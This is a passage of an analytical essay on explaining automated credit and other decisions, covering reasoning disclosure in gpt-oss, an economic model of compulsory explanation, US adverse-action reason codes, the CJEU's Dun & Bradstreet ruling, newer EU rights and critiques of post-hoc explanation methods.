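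OpenAI makes raw reasoning available in its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) says that this text is for analysis and safety research by the people who deploy the models. It advises them not to show the text to end users, because it may contain harmful content or confidential instructions. By that standard, a bank that deploys a model should be able to read the raw reasoning even if its customers can't, but OpenAI doesn't give the bank that access with its hosted models.

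OpenAI had already given gpt-oss away, unlike its hosted models, so hiding its reasoning would have protected very little. Commercial interest explains the difference between the two cases well, and so does the concern about copies without safeguards, if the hosted models are more dangerous to copy.

That concern is the strongest safety reason for secrecy, but it justifies less secrecy than the companies' guides describe. It justifies hiding the text from anonymous customers who might train on it. A regulator, an auditor or a bank that had agreed not to train on it would pose much less risk, yet according to Anthropic's guide, no display setting returns the raw text to anyone. Secrecy also creates a safety risk. As O'Shei points out, the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and a customer who can't see it may not stop the process in time.

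The safety reasons are probably sincere, but they don't explain the whole policy, since OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons from the start. In this case, neither a lack of technique nor the cost of producing an explanation keeps the text from the customer.

### A model of compulsory explanation

Firms might hold back even if explaining were free and revealed nothing useful to rivals or cheats. Mohammadi and colleagues reach this conclusion with an economic model of two competing firms, which we can treat as lenders. A customer's benefit from lender i is

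V + θ·qᵢ − pᵢ − t·(1 − ξ)·|x − eᵢ|

V is the basic value of a loan, qᵢ is the quality of the lender's service, pᵢ is its price, and θ is how much this customer cares about quality. The last term is the loss from an unsuitable explanation. The two lenders explain in different ways, shown as positions e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 1 on a line, and x is the position that would suit this customer. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for full, and t is how much a bad fit matters. A lender with a share dᵢ of the customers earns pᵢ·dᵢ − β·qᵢ², where β sets the cost of quality. When explanation is compulsory, a regulator chooses ξ, then the lenders choose their quality, and then their prices.

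With partial explanations, each lender has customers whose cases it explains better than its rival does, and it can charge them a little more before they switch. With full explanations, every customer understands both lenders' decisions equally well, so this advantage disappears and the lenders compete on price. When explanations are the main thing that divides customers, both lenders choose the same quality and charge t·(1 − ξ), and each earns

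t·(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β)

The subtracted part is what the lender has already spent on quality. If t is 100, β is 1/144 and V is 20, the results are:

| Required explanation | Price | Profit per lender | Average customer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 13.5 |
| 96% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| 98% | 2 | 0 | 23.5 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | 0, because both lenders leave |

Customers gain from each increase up to 98 per cent, then lose everything when the lenders go out of business. A rule requiring full explanations can therefore harm the customers it is meant to help.

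The result is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that compulsory explanation generally leaves society at least as well off as optional explanation, provided the regulator picks the right level. In this version of the model, whenever a full explanation requirement drives out both lenders, the formula implies that they could survive a requirement of almost 97 per cent. In our example, the paper's formula gives 96 per cent as the level they would choose without regulation. If both lenders use the same method of explanation, a full requirement can instead leave the model with no stable outcome, which is not a prediction of harm. These results do not justify a bank's giving no reasons at all.

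The harm depends mainly on the assumption that the lenders differ in little besides their explanations. Real banks also differ in their branches, speed and existing customers, so they would keep some power to charge more. The harm also depends on lenders paying for quality before they set prices, and on both of them leaving. If only one left, the other could stay and raise its price, and customers would lose less. The harm would still occur if explaining were not free, since the cost would only make the lenders leave sooner.

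The model also leaves out our applicant's situation. It assumes that every customer buys from one of the firms, so nobody goes without a loan. It treats wanting an explanation as a matter of taste, and leaves out the main benefit the applicant would get from one, which is finding a mistake in their file.

Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, describes the version accepted by the journal *Marketing Science*, which applies the idea to insurance. Davis writes that customers may prefer partial explanations because these encourage firms to offer better products, and that the researchers recommend letting firms choose how much to explain. In the table above, by contrast, quality is the same at every level of explanation and the harm comes entirely from price competition. A regulator would need to know which effect is at work in a particular market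 before relying on the recommendation.

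## What firms do when the law requires explanations

A law that requires explanations raises the expected penalty for not giving them but does not change the available techniques, so firms' responses are a rough test of whether they could have explained their decisions before. Credit is a useful case because American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and European lenders have had a broader duty since 2018.

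### Reason codes in American lending

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, anyone refused credit has a right to the specific reasons. The lender must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days, that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or to cite internal policy. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

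Lenders usually automate the choice with reason codes, a list of standard phrases that each stand for one feature of the model. The commentary describes one acceptable way to pick them, which is to compare the refused applicant with people who only just passed and report the features on which the applicant did worst by comparison. We can try this on the bank's scorecard, which gives two points for a late payment and one each for low income and high debt, and refuses anyone with two or more. People who only just pass have exactly one point. Suppose three-quarters of them have it for low income and a quarter for high debt:

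| Feature | Our applicant's points | Average for people who only just pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| High debt | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Low income | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The notice would list the late payment first, then the debt, then the income. But the commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. If 50 per cent of them have high debt and 40 per cent have low income, the differences become 0.50 for debt and 0.60 for income, so a notice that lists income second and debt third would also be lawful.

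A lender with a black-box model can do much the same with Shapley values, by using approved applicants as the reference group and turning the largest negative scores into codes. American lenders have therefore been able to give reasons even when their models are complex, which is evidence that a legal duty can lead firms to provide explanations they might otherwise leave out.

These explanations give little detail, however. From the phrase "late payment", our applicant can tell which record to check, but not that clearing it would still leave two points, enough for a refusal. Lenders also gave vague reasons long before they used machine learning. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court held that "credit references are insufficient" was not specific enough, and criticised the lender for relying on a sample checklist.

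*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty in India, where the central bank requires lenders to state in writing the main reasons for refusing a loan. A bank whose model combines several hundred decision trees could report the feature ranked highest by a local approximation of the model, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards. The officer's sentence would be the easiest to read but the least likely to reflect how the model reached its decision.

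### The circulars that no longer stand

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders not to just tick the closest reason on the sample form. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "income insufficient" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

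Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025 through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a notice that covered 67 guidance documents. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a summary by the law firm WBK, lists several items on refusals by AI or complex credit models among those withdrawn.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require American lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circulars, withdrawn in May 2025, only explained how the bureau interpreted those rules. Their withdrawal may still have reduced the chance of a penalty for vague reasons, while the methods for producing good reasons are no worse. Comparing notices from before and after the withdrawal would therefore be a useful test of whether lenders give explanations because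 they are able to or because they expect someone to check.

### A refused phone contract

The GDPR covers more than credit. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a firm makes a decision about them by automated means alone and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble.

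The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

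In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, and its decision became final. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing further since the ruling. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what the agency should disclose, including the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer. The Viennese court asked the EU's judges whether the law required all this.

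### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let them give their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step of the computation would meet this requirement, and the expert had asked for too much information of this kind.

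The judges also held that a system's complexity doesn't relieve a firm of the duty to explain it. The capability argument therefore fails as a legal defence, though it may still be true that no method exists for explaining some systems. A firm that can't explain a system would have to stop using it for these decisions or break the law.

For credit profiles, the judges suggested that the Viennese court might accept a statement of how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Without revealing any weights, our bank could tell the applicant in one sentence that it had used their income, debt and payment record, and that it would have approved the loan if they had not made the late payment and had either a higher income or less debt.

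Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a firm that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when access would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. In Eric Loomis's case, by contrast, the Wisconsin court let the owner of COMPAS keep its method secret from him. The European procedure protects a firm against its competitors without letting it decide alone what to withhold, but it works only if the authority has the staff and expertise to examine the model.

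An earlier ruling by the same court dealt with part of the problem of outside suppliers. In December 2023, the court decided that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The agency then owes the applicant an explanation too, so the applicant can ask the agency if the bank doesn't know how the score works.

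### Two newer European rights

The GDPR has an obvious gap, which is that a firm can escape the rules on automated decisions by giving a person a real part in the decision. Regulators don't accept someone who merely approves every score, but a loan officer who seriously considers each case takes the decision outside those rules, even if the model's recommendation usually prevails. Two newer laws reach some of these decisions:

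| Law | Which decisions | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
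| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable |

The credit directive matters most to our applicant. The duty to explain applies whenever automated processing is involved in the assessment, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer approve the result. The applicant can also ask for a person to intervene and for the bank to review its decision. The directive has applied for only about two weeks, so it's too early to know how lenders will respond.

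The start date for Article 86 is uncertain. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, gives 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to delay the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so a firm could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

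Article 86 of the AI Act may add little for borrowers. It applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that the credit directive therefore applies instead for credit scoring. Article 86 should matter more for job applicants, because the AI Act lists recruitment systems as high-risk and no equivalent directive exists.

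### What people have received

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from complaints. In one Austrian case, an energy supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month and checked them against a credit agency's database. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that one applicant applied at 13:25 on 17 October 2023, received a welcome message at 13:29 and was refused at 13:30. The only reason given was an "insufficient creditworthiness assessment" after a standard check, a kind of phrase that Regulation B forbids in the United States.

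On 28 May 2025, an Austrian court applied the new EU ruling to a credit agency. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had claimed that it held no specific scoring data on the complainant. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness", in 2016 and 2018. The agency had also ignored the court's repeated requests to submit its alleged trade secrets. The court gave it four weeks to comply. The agency needed no new method of explanation to disclose a score it had already sold to other companies, and doing so would have cost very little.

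German regulators have fined lenders for similar failures. A bank in Berlin was fined €300,000 for not properly explaining an automated refusal of a credit card, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that a financial company in Hamburg was fined €492,000 for not giving meaningful information about automated refusals of credit cards. The same article reports that noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complains more broadly that credit agencies' explanations of their scoring are often cursory. noyb is not neutral, since it brings cases against such companies.

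These cases can't show how common bad explanations are, because satisfied applicants don't complain and neither do people who never learn that a machine made the decision. A regulator could find out by checking the stated reasons for a random sample of refusals against the model. Where the details are known, firms sent stock phrases or withheld facts they already had, which suggests weak incentives or a preference for secrecy more than a lack of technical means.

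Until recently, European penalties were also small and slow to arrive. Five years passed between CK's final victory in Austria and the ruling on what it entitled her to. In October 2026, though, the Dutch regulator announced a far larger penalty. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber used software to block drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low ratings, and did not adequately inform the drivers about these automated decisions. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022.

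The fine is about forty times the €20 million in Zhang's comparison of fines with lost profit, so a large firm might now reach a different answer from the imaginary shop's. But the fine covers both unlawful automation and missing information, and the regulator's summary doesn't divide the sum between them. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

The law also seems to influence which models lenders choose. Górski cites research in which banks preferred simpler models that were accurate enough, and identifies legislation as one of the main reasons firms adopt internal rules on explanation. But the banks used the models' readability mainly to improve them. So a bank may respond to a legal duty by building a system it could explain to customers, yet still not explain it to them.

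### A "regulatory fiction"

Some legal scholars expect little even from firms that try to comply. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a firm can formally meet its duty with information that customers can't use. A borrower might learn from an attribution that age contributed 40 per cent of a refusal, but not whether the bank was allowed to consider age or how to object. When researchers showed lawyers texts with words highlighted by LIME and similar methods, the lawyers did not know how to interpret the highlighting. The legal experts in State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues' *The explanation dialogues* (2025) likewise found explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information.

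Górski would have lenders justify their decisions instead. A judge gives the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, and isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A bank should likewise set out the facts of the case, the contract terms and legal rules that apply, and why it considers those facts relevant. A judge who consults an expert can't just report that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to defer to a credit agency in that way either.

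This would improve on a stock phrase, but it carries a serious risk. A judge who writes down reasons commits to them, and an appeal court can overturn the judgment if those reasons are bad. But if the bank's staff write a persuasive argument after the model has decided, it may have nothing to do with why the model refused the loan. Górski suggests that language models could draft such justifications using technical explanations and logical rules, and accepts that the models may invent things. The applicant needs both a justification and a faithful explanation.

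Existing explanation methods also don't fully meet legal requirements. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods don't fully provide them, especially correctness and an indication of certainty. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, *Explainable AI for the EU right to explanation*, found that most of the research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

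*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) lists the properties that the AI Act requires, which a legal expert grouped, and ranks explanation methods by how well they match those properties. The ranking could help a firm choose a method, but it can't show that a particular explanation is true.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

The EU's judges tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines whether common explanation methods help people contest decisions. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. Most people would expect the opposite, so the model is probably wrong about some similar cases, but it could still be right about this applicant. The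 paper shows that counterfactuals and several other methods have the same limit. Even combined with sound intuitions, they reveal errors in similar cases but give too little ground for overturning the decision itself.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **Incorrect values:** the bank used a wrong fact, and correcting it changes the outcome.
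- **Conflicting models:** other models with equally good support disagree about this person.
- **Neglected evidence:** the bank ignored a fact that would have outweighed the others, such as a guarantor who will repay the loan if the borrower can't.

If an applicant's only problem is a late payment, the bank's formula gives a score of 0.40 and the bank refuses the loan. If the record of that payment is wrong, correcting it raises the score to 0.60, and the bank should lend. The same correction wouldn't get our applicant a loan, because the bank would still refuse over low income and high debt. To decide whether a dispute is worth the trouble, an applicant needs to know which facts counted and what the result would be with the wrong one corrected.

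Conflicting models wouldn't help our applicant either, because the formula, the scorecard and the rule list all reject the application. Such conflicts could help people near the cut-off, though a bank might object that it could find one good model that approves almost anyone in that group. Someone would have to decide how many models must disagree before a refusal becomes indefensible. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence. They also observe that firms have little incentive to hand over material that people could use against them, as we should expect if secrecy is part of why explanations are missing.

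Counterfactuals may be more useful if people can ask for more than one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* agrees that a single counterfactual often can't support a challenge, because the necessary information is too complex or depends on expert knowledge. It proposes letting people query the model several times and giving them background information about it and a case-worker to help. Our applicant could then ask what would happen if the late payment were removed, instead of relying on whichever change the bank chose to mention. But case-workers cost money, and repeated queries make the model easier to copy.

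### Are post-hoc explanations worth requiring?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue that the law shouldn't require the usual kind of explanation. They argue that the public is promised the reasons for a system's decision but gets the output of a second algorithm that imitates the first. They call such algorithms "insincere-by-design". In their view, the explanations often can't guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support moral and legal judgments such as blame. Where people need the reasons, Babic and Cohen would use an interpretable model.

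In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2024) also consider explainable AI an insufficient and even risky tool for protecting people's rights, and urge regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation. They worry that firms could misuse explanations and harm the people meant to benefit from them. The experiment in which even a general description of an AI system discouraged appeals partly supports that worry.

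The objection is strong against explanations from a separate model that imitates the bank's, such as LIME's weighted sum, because a letter based on it could name a factor that hardly affected the decision. It is much weaker against statements that the bank tests on its own model. For example, the bank can rerun an application without the late payment and report the result, and a regulator can repeat the test. The statement can also help the applicant plan, as long as the bank keeps the same model and the applicant can make the change.

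Babic and Cohen could reply that a true statement about one change doesn't reveal why the model made its decision, and that the bank chooses which change to report and could leave out one that reveals discrimination. An interpretable model would expose the discrimination at once. For ordinary credit data, such a model is usually almost as accurate as a black box, so their remedy is practical there. The European laws don't require an interpretable model, and the CJEU left open which form of explanation is enough. A lender can therefore keep its black box and choose the least revealing statement that a regulator will accept, unless the regulator asks for further reruns that it chooses itself.
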